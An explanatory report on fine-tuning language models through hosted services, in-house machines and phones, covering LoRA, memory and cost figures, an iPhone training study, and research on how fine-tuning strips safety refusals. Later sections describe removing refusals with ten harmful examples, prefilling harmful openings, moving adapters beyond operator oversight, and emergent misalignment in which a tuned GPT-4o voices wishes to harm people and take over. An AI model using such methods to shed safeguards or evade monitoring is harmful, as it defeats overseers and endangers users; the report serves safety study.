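# Fine-tuning through hosted services, on company machines and on personal devices: how the risks and controls differ

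## What is fine-tuning, and who controls what in each setting?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller dataset, so that it does a particular job better or answers in a particular way. A hospital might fine-tune a language model to write discharge letters in its house format, and a software company might train one to use its internal tools. Fine-tuning matters for AI safety because it can weaken the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the finished model can store pieces of the data it learned from. The training is much the same whether it runs on a company's hosted service, on an organisation's own machines or on a person's phone or laptop. The three settings differ in who holds the model, who sees the data and who can intervene.

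### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to generate text. Given some text, the program calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on a very large body of writing, and commercial developers usually add safety training afterwards. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes training, which adjusts the weights, from inference, which is the use of a trained model on new input. Fine-tuning, unlike inference, changes the weights. It starts from an existing model, called the base model, which someone else has usually built.

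The commonest kind is supervised fine-tuning, in which every training example pairs an input with the answer the trainer wants. For a customer-support model, the input might be the message "I was charged twice in March", and the desired answer "Category: billing. Priority: high. Reply: We are sorry about the double charge and will refund it this week." For each pair, the training program computes how probable the base model finds the desired answer, token by token, and turns the result into a single number, the loss:

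loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the customer's message and yₜ is the t-th token of the desired answer. The loss is near zero if the model already gives each of these tokens a probability close to one, and large if it gives them low probabilities. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and goes on to the next batch of pairs. The arithmetic is the same whether the desired answers are polite replies about refunds or instructions for breaking into a bank.

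Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model without giving it the desired answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The grader can be a human expert, a short program or another model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a console, in preview since September 2026, where customers supply Python code or a model as the grader. For the support example, a program could compare the refund in each answer with the billing record and award one point for a match. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) advertises the method as needing only a small set of prompts, while older methods need large datasets. Because the grader mostly defines what the model is taught, someone who reads only the prompts may learn little about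 what the trainer intends.

Both kinds of training can change every weight in the model, but many services change none of the original ones and train a small add-on, using a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the model stores its weights in a matrix W, a grid of numbers with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The tuned layer computes with

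W + BA

in place of W. The number r, the rank, is small. Suppose W measures 4,096 by 4,096, which makes 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, the value in the sample code of Twinkle's *Tinker Client*, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. Training usually begins with B set to zero, so that the first step starts from exactly the base model. The price is that BA can express only fairly simple changes to W. Microsoft tells its customers that this does not significantly affect performance; Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, says more cautiously that LoRA equals full fine-tuning "for many important use cases".

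The finished pair of matrices is the LoRA adapter. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article on one of the services covered below, describes it as two small matrices that modify a pretrained model's weights at inference. The adapter is useless without its base model, but whoever holds both can attach it, detach it, or permanently add BA into W. Adding BA into W produces an ordinary set of weights with no visible sign of the merge.

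Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while giving a model documents to read does not. A company can paste its refund policy into every request, or have software search its files and insert the relevant page, and the model uses that text only for that answer. If the policy contains a mistake or a customer's address, deleting the page keeps it out of the next answer. After fine-tuning, the effect of the training data is spread through the weights and influences every answer, and deleting the original file does not change the model. Microsoft points out that a tuned model needs fewer examples and instructions in each request, which can cut cost and delay. Its guide still recommends trying an existing model first and skipping training if that model works well enough.

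### Three settings

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends data or training commands over the internet and the operator's machines change the weights. In the classic version, described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer builds a dataset, uploads it, starts a job and evaluates the resulting model. In-house fine-tuning runs on machines that the organisation controls, in its own building or in rented cloud space. On-device personalisation adapts a model to one person on that person's phone or computer.

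| | Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model | In-house fine-tuning | On-device personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The operator | The organisation, usually as a download of an open-weight model | The device, in a copy from its maker, an app or a download |
| Training data | The customer, with a copy on the operator's machines | The organisation | The person, on the device |
| Training code | The operator; the customer chooses settings | The organisation | The maker of the device or app, or a person with their own tools |
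| Finished adapter | The operator, for the customer's use | The organisation | The device |
| Usage logs | The operator; the customer can keep its own | The organisation | The device, unless the app sends them elsewhere |

The weights of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, stay with its developer, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The customer in the first column therefore pays for a tuned model but never holds its weights, and has only the right to send it questions. The operator may also be a different company from the developer. Anthropic develops Claude, but when customers could first tune its small Claude 3 Haiku model on general release, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon's Bedrock platform as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. Amazon trains a copy there that only the customer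 can use.

The second column includes some rented machines. Google Cloud, for example, sells two arrangements. One is a managed service for tuning Google's own Gemini models. The other is a cluster of GPUs, the processors that carry out the training calculations, on which the customer runs its own training program, packaged in a container. Google owns the hardware in both cases, but in the second the customer decides what runs on it, so that arrangement belongs with in-house fine-tuning.

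### Tinker and the blurred boundary

Some newer services fit neither of the first two columns. The best documented is Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025. The customer writes the training loop, an ordinary Python program that runs on a laptop without a GPU, and the program sends commands to the operator's machines. The documentation, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, lists four main ones:

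- `forward_backward` sends a batch of examples and a loss function; the operator's GPUs compute the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses those gradients to update the weights. Since Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, the numbers that change are those in B and A, as University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains.
- `sample` generates text from the base model with the current adapter attached.
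- `save_state` stores a checkpoint, from which the training can resume later.

A supervised run mostly repeats the first two commands. A reinforcement run also calls `sample`, scores the answers with the customer's own code, which can stay on the customer's laptop, and feeds the scores into the next `forward_backward`.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) assures customers that their data and training loop stay under their control. Every `forward_backward` command still sends training examples to the operator's machines, because the GPUs need the text to compute a gradient, so the data is not secret from the operator. The company promises that customers' content remains their property and that it never trains on that content. The operator receives the examples in batches and may never get a complete dataset with a description of its purpose.

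The larger difference from the table is that customers can download their trained weights after the run and use them outside Tinker, for instance with another company that runs models for a fee. The base models are open-weight, so the adapter works wherever the base model can run, and the operator no longer controls the adapter or the usage logs. A customer couldn't use an adapter for GPT-4.1 even if OpenAI provided it, because GPT-4.1's own weights aren't public.

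Other companies divide the work in the same way. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* leaves the training loop to the customer and runs the infrastructure, for open models "you own". Baseten offers commands with the same names and one for downloading a checkpoint. Twinkle accepts code written for Tinker and sends it to the server address the user enters. A user can therefore switch a script from hosted to in-house fine-tuning by changing one line to the address of a company machine.

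### What the main companies offer

OpenAI, whose service made fine-tuning of closed models commonplace, is phasing that service out. It closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reasons on its page of retirement dates.

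Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. The August version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. In October the company added GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller variants to the list, with a shutdown date of 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the tuned model for eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity for longer.

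Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, is moving more slowly. In February 2026 it extended GPT-4o tuning for organisations that signed up by the end of March, and it will keep the tuned models running until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's date. By May it had also made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though with restricted access.

Google is expanding its fine-tuning options. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud, but the entries for Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two newer models released that month, do not list tuning among their capabilities. Anthropic offers the least fine-tuning. As of mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, several of Meta's open-weight Llama models and only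 one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Anthropic's own service had no fine-tuning as of May, according to a blog post by Shankaran, who runs a company that builds on such models. The post is a vendor's account, but it is consistent with Amazon's list. On this evidence, the closed models that outsiders can tune are mostly older or smaller than their developers' flagship models.

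The added choice has come from open-weight models. Tinker began with 14 models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and added more than 20 in its first year, the largest with about a trillion weights. Amazon extended Bedrock's reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models in February 2026, with an interface compatible with OpenAI's. A month later, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) covered models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion weights on another Amazon platform. Microsoft has added four open models to Foundry, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Gemma 4, Google's own open-weight family. Amazon's and Microsoft's additions include gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights, so customers can keep fine-tuning an OpenAI model after January on other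 companies' machines, without OpenAI's involvement.

These catalogues show what sellers offer, and a longer list does not prove that more people are training models. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports a less optimistic view from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI. Voss thinks the field has split between a few firms with their own specialists and GPU clusters, which train more than ever, and everyone else, who have turned to improving the prompts and tools around a model without training it. Options on personal devices have narrowed in one respect, because Apple has ended its support for adapters. If Voss is right, a growing share of fine-tuning happens where the customer holds the weights and no operator monitors it.

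For any risk of fine-tuning, the questions are who could notice a problem and who could stop it. Noticing that a fine-tuned model is dangerous or leaks its training data requires access to the data, the model's answers or the logs, while stopping it requires control of the weights or the machines that run them. OpenAI has both access and control for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Thinking Machines Lab has both during a Tinker run, but loses them over any copy that the customer takes elsewhere. When a company trains a model on its own premises, or a person trains one on a laptop, outsiders have neither unless a law or contract gives it to them.

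## What does fine-tuning cost, and where can it run?

How much fine-tuning happens without an operator seeing it depends partly on how many people can afford it. A small job on a hosted service now costs a few dollars, and a recent iPhone can adapt a 3-billion-weight model to one person in under two hours. Memory is the main obstacle to training on one's own hardware, because training all of a model's weights can take eight times as much memory as storing them.

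### Memory

A weight in the usual 16-bit format takes 2 bytes. To train it, the machine has to keep several more numbers beside it. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that tracks two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. In a common set-up, the bytes per weight add up to

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (more precise copy of the weight) + 4 + 4 (Adam's two averages) = 16

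A model with 3 billion weights then needs 48 GB, one with 8 billion needs 128 GB, and one with 70 billion needs 1,120 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the 70-billion-weight model would fill fourteen H100s.

LoRA avoids most of this because only the adapter's weights need gradients, precise copies and averages. At rank 8, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. Full training of that matrix takes about 268 MB of memory, while LoRA takes 34 MB for the frozen matrix and 1 MB for the adapter.

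Most of what remains is the frozen model, which quantisation shrinks by storing each weight less precisely, for instance as a 4-bit code. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) uses a version in which each group of 64 neighbouring weights shares a scale and an offset, which turn the codes back into approximate weights. If the scale and offset take 16 bits each, each weight takes 4.5 bits on average, a little over a quarter of its original size.

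| Weights in the model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA on a 16-bit model | LoRA on a 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 48 GB | 6 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 16 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 140 GB | 39 GB |

These figures leave out the adapter's small share and also the activations, which can be large. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer computes from the training text. The machine needs them again when it calculates the gradients, and longer texts produce more of them. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by keeping only the inputs to some of the model's blocks (its repeated groups of layers) and recomputing the rest when the gradient calculation reaches them. For a 3-billion-weight model with 36 blocks and texts of 1,024 tokens, Geyko and colleagues fitted their measurements with

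peak memory in MB = 8.1 × 36/K + 282 × K + 3,610

where K is the number of blocks per checkpoint. A stored block input takes 8.1 MB, the activations inside one block take 282 MB, and 3,610 MB covers everything else, including the weights. With a checkpoint at every block, the total is 4.2 GB. With one every nine blocks it is 6.2 GB, which was already too much for their phone. With all 36 blocks in one group the formula gives 13.8 GB, more than the 12 GB installed in the phone. The recomputation slowed training by 15 to 23 per cent.

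### Why LoRA saves less arithmetic

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes six operations per weight for each token. The forward pass uses two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass uses two more to carry the error signal to the previous layer and another two to compute the weight's gradient. LoRA skips only the gradient step for the frozen weights, because the error signal must still pass back through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. This reduces the computation by about a third, from six operations to four.

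Checkpointing cancels that saving because it repeats the forward pass, which takes two operations per weight. A LoRA run with a checkpoint at every block does roughly as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning without checkpoints. On the iPhone, the adapter's calculations took 4 to 7 per cent of the time in each training step, and the frozen model took nearly all the rest. Making the adapter even smaller would therefore save hardly any time.

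### What hosted services charge

Most hosted services charge for each token the model trains on, and a text counts again on every pass. Together AI's *Pricing* gives the rule:

billed tokens = passes × training tokens + evaluations × validation tokens

The validation tokens belong to examples that the customer holds back to check progress. Suppose a company has 5,000 support messages with answers, each pair about 500 tokens long, and trains on them three times. That is 7.5 million training tokens. Without validation, the job would cost:

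| Service and model | Price per million training tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | $25.00 | $187.50 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 mini | $5.00 | $37.50 |
| Tinker, Inkling 2 Small | $1.50 | $11.25 |
| Together AI, lowest LoRA rate | $0.48 | $3.60 |
| Tinker, Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $3.30 |

The first two prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list as of November 2026, and are now available only to existing fine-tuning customers. The price for Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab's newest model, comes from 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The version that handles very long texts costs twice as much, at $3. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, gives the Qwen3-8B price that took effect in July, but Thinking Machines Lab has since announced price cuts, so the current figure may be lower. The Together AI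 price is the least certain because it comes from a third-party price tracker, Costbench, in *Lamini vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing*. Costbench lists full fine-tuning there at $0.54, only an eighth more than LoRA.

Inkling 2 Small is cheap to train for its size. It has 594 billion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 17 billion of them for any one token. Training it costs about three and a half times as much per token as training Qwen3-8B, which has about a seventieth as many weights. The price seems to depend much more on the amount of computation than on the memory required. For someone using their own machines, memory matters more than computation because the whole model has to fit, and even at 4.5 bits per weight it takes about 334 GB.

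Reinforcement fine-tuning costs more because the model has to write the answers it learns from. If it writes eight answers of 1,000 tokens each to 1,000 prompts, it produces 8 million tokens. At Inkling 2 Small's rates, writing those tokens costs $8 and training on them costs $12, so one pass comes to about $20, plus a little for reading the prompts. OpenAI charged by time instead. Its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* set the price at $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, which no longer appears among the fine-tuning options in OpenAI's November price list.

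Training is often a small part of the cost of fine-tuning. Together AI charges separately, by the minute, to keep a tuned model available on its machines, and Costbench estimates that this costs $4,700 a month. Costbench also estimates $3,000 to $8,000 of labour for preparing the data. Both estimates are rough, but even if they are several times too high, each cost is far larger than that of a $4 training run.

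An organisation with its own GPUs can train small models for less. Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as the GPU time alone for models that a customer could run itself, which would put the support job at one or two dollars. Huynh writes for Beam, a cloud company with an interest in the comparison, and the estimate leaves out staff time. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, lists the work involved in using an organisation's own machines: setting up jobs, scheduling GPUs and maintaining the software environment. Stanford still requires researchers to use its own machines for sensitive data. At the time, it had not approved Together AI or Tinker for any Stanford data because it had no agreement with either company. Such rules can determine where a hospital or university trains a model, regardless of price.

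### A complete training run on an iPhone

In October 2026, Geyko and colleagues at Saarland University in Germany reported the first measurements of complete training runs for a multi-billion-weight model on a phone. They trained SmolLM3-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion weights, on an iPhone 17 Pro. Earlier researchers had timed single training steps or trained smaller models, as MobileFineTuner does on Android with models of up to about a billion weights.

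The researchers split the training in two. On a server, they first trained an adapter on many people's records to teach the model the task, then merged it into the base model. The phone then trained a second adapter, of rank 8, on one person's records. The records came from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalisation. In the timed runs, they were product reviews, and the model learned to predict each review's star rating. Each training example also included up to four of the person's earlier reviews, and the phone went through the whole history three times.

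Memory limited which models the phone could fine-tune, because its operating system, iOS, stops any app that uses more than about 6 GB. SmolLM3-3B, stored at 4 bits and with a checkpoint at every block, peaked at 4.1 GB on examples of 1,024 tokens, long enough for 92 per cent of the records. When training ran without checkpoints, iOS stopped the app at 512 tokens. Qwen3-8B trained on examples of up to 256 tokens, but only 0.3 per cent of the records were that short. For this phone and this kind of data, the practical limit is therefore between 3 and 8 billion weights.

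Heat cut the phone's speed by about half, from 166 tokens per second when cold to between 83 and 89 within about half an hour in every plugged-in run. Pausing for one or three seconds after each step, or resting for two minutes after every ten, cooled the phone somewhat but meant fewer steps per hour than training without a break. Once the phone has slowed down, the time and energy used per token stay steady at about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules. An app can therefore estimate from the length of someone's history how long the training will take and whether the battery will last.

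| Records in the history | Training tokens | Time when plugged in | Result on battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 0.64 million | 1.9 hours | Finished in 1.74 hours, using 47% of a charge |
| 550 | 1.11 million | 3.5 hours | Finished in 3.07 hours, using 80% of a charge |
| 987 | 2.35 million | 7.2 hours | Phone shut down after 3.63 hours, 55% of the way through |

The 550-record run finished only because it started from a full charge. Two other attempts started at about 85 per cent, and the one the researchers describe in detail stopped 60 steps short of the end. An ordinary user could easily make the same mistake. The app also has to stay open with the screon on throughout, because iOS cuts off its access to the GPU within seconds of it moving to the background. Android is less strict about background work, so this obstacle may be specific to Apple.

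A software fault accounted for part of the time and energy used in training. MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, had a fast routine for the backward pass through 4-bit weights, but the routine contained errors and MLX never called it. Before the researchers fixed this, the 405-record run took 2.55 hours and used 50% more energy than it did afterward. MLX now includes the fix. The researchers checked ten other programs for running or training models and found only one with a comparable routine, so training on phones could take considerably less time and energy without new hardware.

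The whole 405-record run is tiny by the standards of AI training. At six operations per weight and token, it comes to

6 × 3 billion × 640,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

which is far below the compute thresholds in AI laws. A data-centre GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 40 seconds. At Tinker's July price for Qwen3-8B, a larger model, training on the same number of tokens would cost 28 cents.

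### What the phone's adapters gained

The benefit depended heavily on the task. Geyko and colleagues tested personal adapters on seven LaMP tasks, using a server, and found a large gain on only one. In movie tagging, where the model predicts which tag a person would give a film, accuracy rose from 36.1 to 48.8 per cent. To check that this came from learning about the individual, they trained each person's adapter on somebody else's history, which added only 1.2 points. News categorisation and headline writing improved by less than a point, and two other writing tasks got slightly worse. In rating prediction, the task used in the timed runs, the average error fell slightly, from 0.223 to 0.205 stars. That result is weak evidence in either direction because it is based on about one test question per person.

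They then repeated the movie-tagging test entirely on the phone. Accuracy rose from 36.6 to 48.6 per cent, almost the same as on the server, although the two sets of adapters gave different answers to 7.8 per cent of the questions. Training took a median of three minutes, because half of these people had 36 records or fewer. Most people had fewer than 100 records and gained between 0 and 4 points on average, while the eight with 100 or more gained 17. Those eight also supplied many of the test questions, so the overall gain of 12 points falls to 2.7 when every person counts equally.

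So a personal adapter helps most where training takes longest. Adapting only the last 24 of the 36 blocks partly solves this problem. It raised the phone's training speed by 34 to 45 per cent and kept 91 per cent of the overall movie-tagging gain, though only 66 per cent of the average gain per person. The study shows that a phone can train an adapter as good as a server's, but it covers only one phone model and one benchmark, and it doesn't show whether an adapter would help with other tasks, such as drafting messages in the owner's style.

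### A model that fine-tuned another model for $426

Computing is now cheap enough that the skilled labour around it often costs more, and models have started to do that labour. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab showed its first Inkling model writing, running and evaluating its own fine-tuning job in 27 minutes, Forkast reported. The demonstration that came with Inkling 2 Small in November used a harder task, built by Proximal, an American AI data company. The model had 12 hours and $500 to spend on Tinker to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a model of about 4 billion weights, to forecast series such as the weather and visits to Wikipedia pages.

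According to 凤凰网, Inkling 2 Small first wrote an evaluation and prepared training examples. It found that eight forecasts meant to vary randomly all used the same random seed, and corrected the setting. It then compared supervised with reinforcement fine-tuning. Reinforcement made the smaller model overconfident and lowered its scores, so Inkling 2 Small dropped that approach, added more recent data and continued with supervised training. The work took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. On data from August and September not used in training, the tuned model's forecasting error was about 15 per cent lower than the base model's.

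This is one run, which the company chose to publish, and a 15 per cent improvement over an untuned small model is not hard to achieve. The model's choices along the way matter more for cost, because a company would otherwise pay a specialist to spot a faulty seed or abandon a method that makes things worse. At $0.44 per million tokens, the $426 would pay for the support job above about 129 times, which shows how much of a real project goes on trial and error. The model that did the work can now also run outside its developer's service. ModelIndex.ai's *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists it as open-weight since 9 November, with five other companies already running it.

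### What cost still prevents

The price of training on a hosted service deters almost nobody. Three passes over a dataset of 500 examples, each 500 tokens long, cost 33 cents for Qwen3-8B on Tinker and $18.75 for GPT-4.1. A customer with bad intentions can afford several attempts at either. OpenAI's decision to turn away new fine-tuning customers keeps out far more people than its prices did. Running costs are a better deterrent, but they only discourage people from keeping a tuned model online for long, and someone who can download the adapter can avoid the hosting fee by running the model at home.

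Cost still limits what people can do in-house with the largest models. The biggest on Tinker have about a trillion weights, which need about 560 GB of memory at 4.5 bits per weight, or 16,000 GB for full fine-tuning, not counting activations. Few individuals own machines with that much memory, though they can rent them. At 4 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model fits on an ordinary laptop with room for the activations of short texts, and a 70-billion-weight model fits on a single H100. People can change how models of these sizes behave by training an adapter, which takes some time but increasingly little expertise.

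A phone's limited memory allows only small models, and heat and battery drain make it inconvenient to train on long histories. These limits reduce the harm a phone-trained model can do, mainly by making it less capable. They do little to stop a determined owner. Training on the 987-record history drained the battery, but it finished in about seven hours once the phone was plugged in.

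## Why does fine-tuning weaken a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning weakens safety training because the loss measures only how well the model reproduces the new examples. If a company trains a model on 5,000 support messages and none asks for help with a burglary, the loss is the same whether the tuned model would refuse such a request or answer it. Gradient updates change the weights to make the support replies more probable, and the model still refuses harmful requests only if those changes happen not to disrupt that behavior. This is true whether the tuning runs on OpenAI's machines, a company's cluster or a phone. Reinforcement fine-tuning has the same problem unless the grader also scores refusals.

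A trainer can add a term for what the loss leaves out:

loss = −Σ log p(new answers) + λ × D

Here D measures how far the model's responses to harmful requests have moved from the base model's, and λ sets how much that movement counts. Ordinary fine-tuning amounts to λ = 0. The loss also has no term for preserving knowledge of geography or French, yet a model tuned on billing messages usually keeps most of both. The lack of a penalty on D therefore doesn't fully explain the damage, and refusals must also be unusually easy to weaken.

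### A few words decide whether a model refuses

Much of the evidence suggests that safety training depends heavily on the first few words of a model's answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. It began 96 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the requests, but to only 2 per cent when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had evidently learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology. When the researchers gave safety-trained models the opening of a harmful answer, the models completed it more than half the time.

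Safety training tends to change the probabilities of a response's first few tokens a great deal and those of later tokens very little, because its examples almost never show a model starting a harmful answer and then stopping. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples reversed the change in those first few tokens. The share of requests the model answered harmfully rose from 1.5 per cent to 22 per cent after two weight updates, 76 per cent after four and 88 per cent after six.

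Newer models behave similarly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary examples and measured how strongly each layer favoured refusing words over complying ones. The signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying in the final layer's state from the model before tuning restored 97 per cent of its preference for refusing. A large effect is unsurprising, since that state almost completely determines the next word. A simpler and more persuasive test was to make the tuned model begin with an apology, which cut harmful answers from 60 to 2 per cent without retraining, although in a version with less safety training they fell only from 86 to 35 per cent. This shows that the model had kept at least part of what it had learned about harmful requests.

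Harmful training data may do deeper damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after a Llama model of the same size was trained on ten harmful examples, the internal directions associated with refusing had themselves moved.

Researchers still disagree about why harmless examples weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations besides the first-words account. Safety may depend on a small number of weights, or the far larger volume of pretraining data may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even when the first updates point away from safety-sensitive directions, the curvature of the loss can bend later updates into them. Another theory is that the damage comes from a few unusual examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful data. Guo and colleagues tested this by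 training only on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, and the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Random examples usually did more damage, so the resemblance increases the damage but isn't necessary for it.

### Harmful, mixed and ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) began this research with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gathered the 330 requests used above, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

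Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent and cost less than 20 cents. With 100 examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from 0.3 to 80 per cent. Ten conversations that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from zero to 87 per cent. Ordinary data did less damage. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent and Llama's from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. Requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning were among those the fine-tuned models were most likely to fulfil.

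Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 92 to 23 per cent. Mixing 1,000 refusals into the Alpaca dataset reduced it from 32 to 22 per cent, four times the rate before fine-tuning.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) later compared the effects of fine-tuning newer open-weight models on harmful, mixed and ordinary data. The ordinary data included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SAMSum, a set of conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

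| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Maths plus 100 harmful examples | 93.6 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| Summaries plus 100 harmful examples | 99.1 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Maths only | 7.6 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| Summaries only | 30.9 | 45.2 | 33.9 |

Mixing harmful examples with ordinary data barely reduces the damage they do. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so adding 100 harmful examples makes them little more than one per cent of the mixture, yet they did almost as much damage as on their own. A likely reason is that a safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer. Each harmful example therefore produces a large gradient on the opening tokens, which matter for refusal, while the maths problems do nothing to preserve refusals. The harmful examples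 are also hard to detect from the model's maths performance. Llama solved 84.7 per cent of the maths test after training on the mixture, compared with 84.9 per cent after training on maths alone.

Results for ordinary data vary much more. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 6 to 75 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7 to 64 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Those runs changed all the weights and went through the data five times, which was harsh, at least for Llama. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69 to 55 per cent after the 100 examples and to 28 per cent after 5,000, when guessing would score about 25. Qwen is better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because its MMLU score fell by less than five points after the 100 examples.

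LoRA weakened safety training much less. After 100 examples, neither original model answered more harmful requests than it had before training. After 5,000, Qwen answered only 9 per cent of them, but Llama answered 45 per cent. Since Tinker and the iPhone experiment both train only LoRA adapters, a short, ordinary job in either place probably weakens safety training less than most fine-tuning does.

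Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) got an even more reassuring result in experiments for their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. After they trained LoRA adapters with one pass through 5,000 Alpaca examples, the refusal rate of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 100 to 99 per cent, and that of a 3-billion-weight Llama model rose from 82 to 95 per cent. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so a reply that said this and then complied would also have counted. Still, the contrast with Guo and colleagues suggests that the model and the intensity of training matter at least as much as whether the data is ordinary.

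Li and colleagues also showed that intensive training can sharply reduce refusals even when an operator screening the dataset would find no harmful content. When they deliberately overtrained the same two models on ten everyday questions and answers, refusals fell from 74 to 6 per cent in Llama and from 100 to 22 per cent in Qwen.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can also make a model give harmful answers when nobody asks for them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and its answers to unrelated questions then included statements about being willing to harm people and wanting to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

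Broad misalignment appeared in 20 per cent of the answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The lower figure is the fairer estimate, because the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which gave interesting results. In a control experiment, they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about whoever was writing the code, and not only on the flaws.

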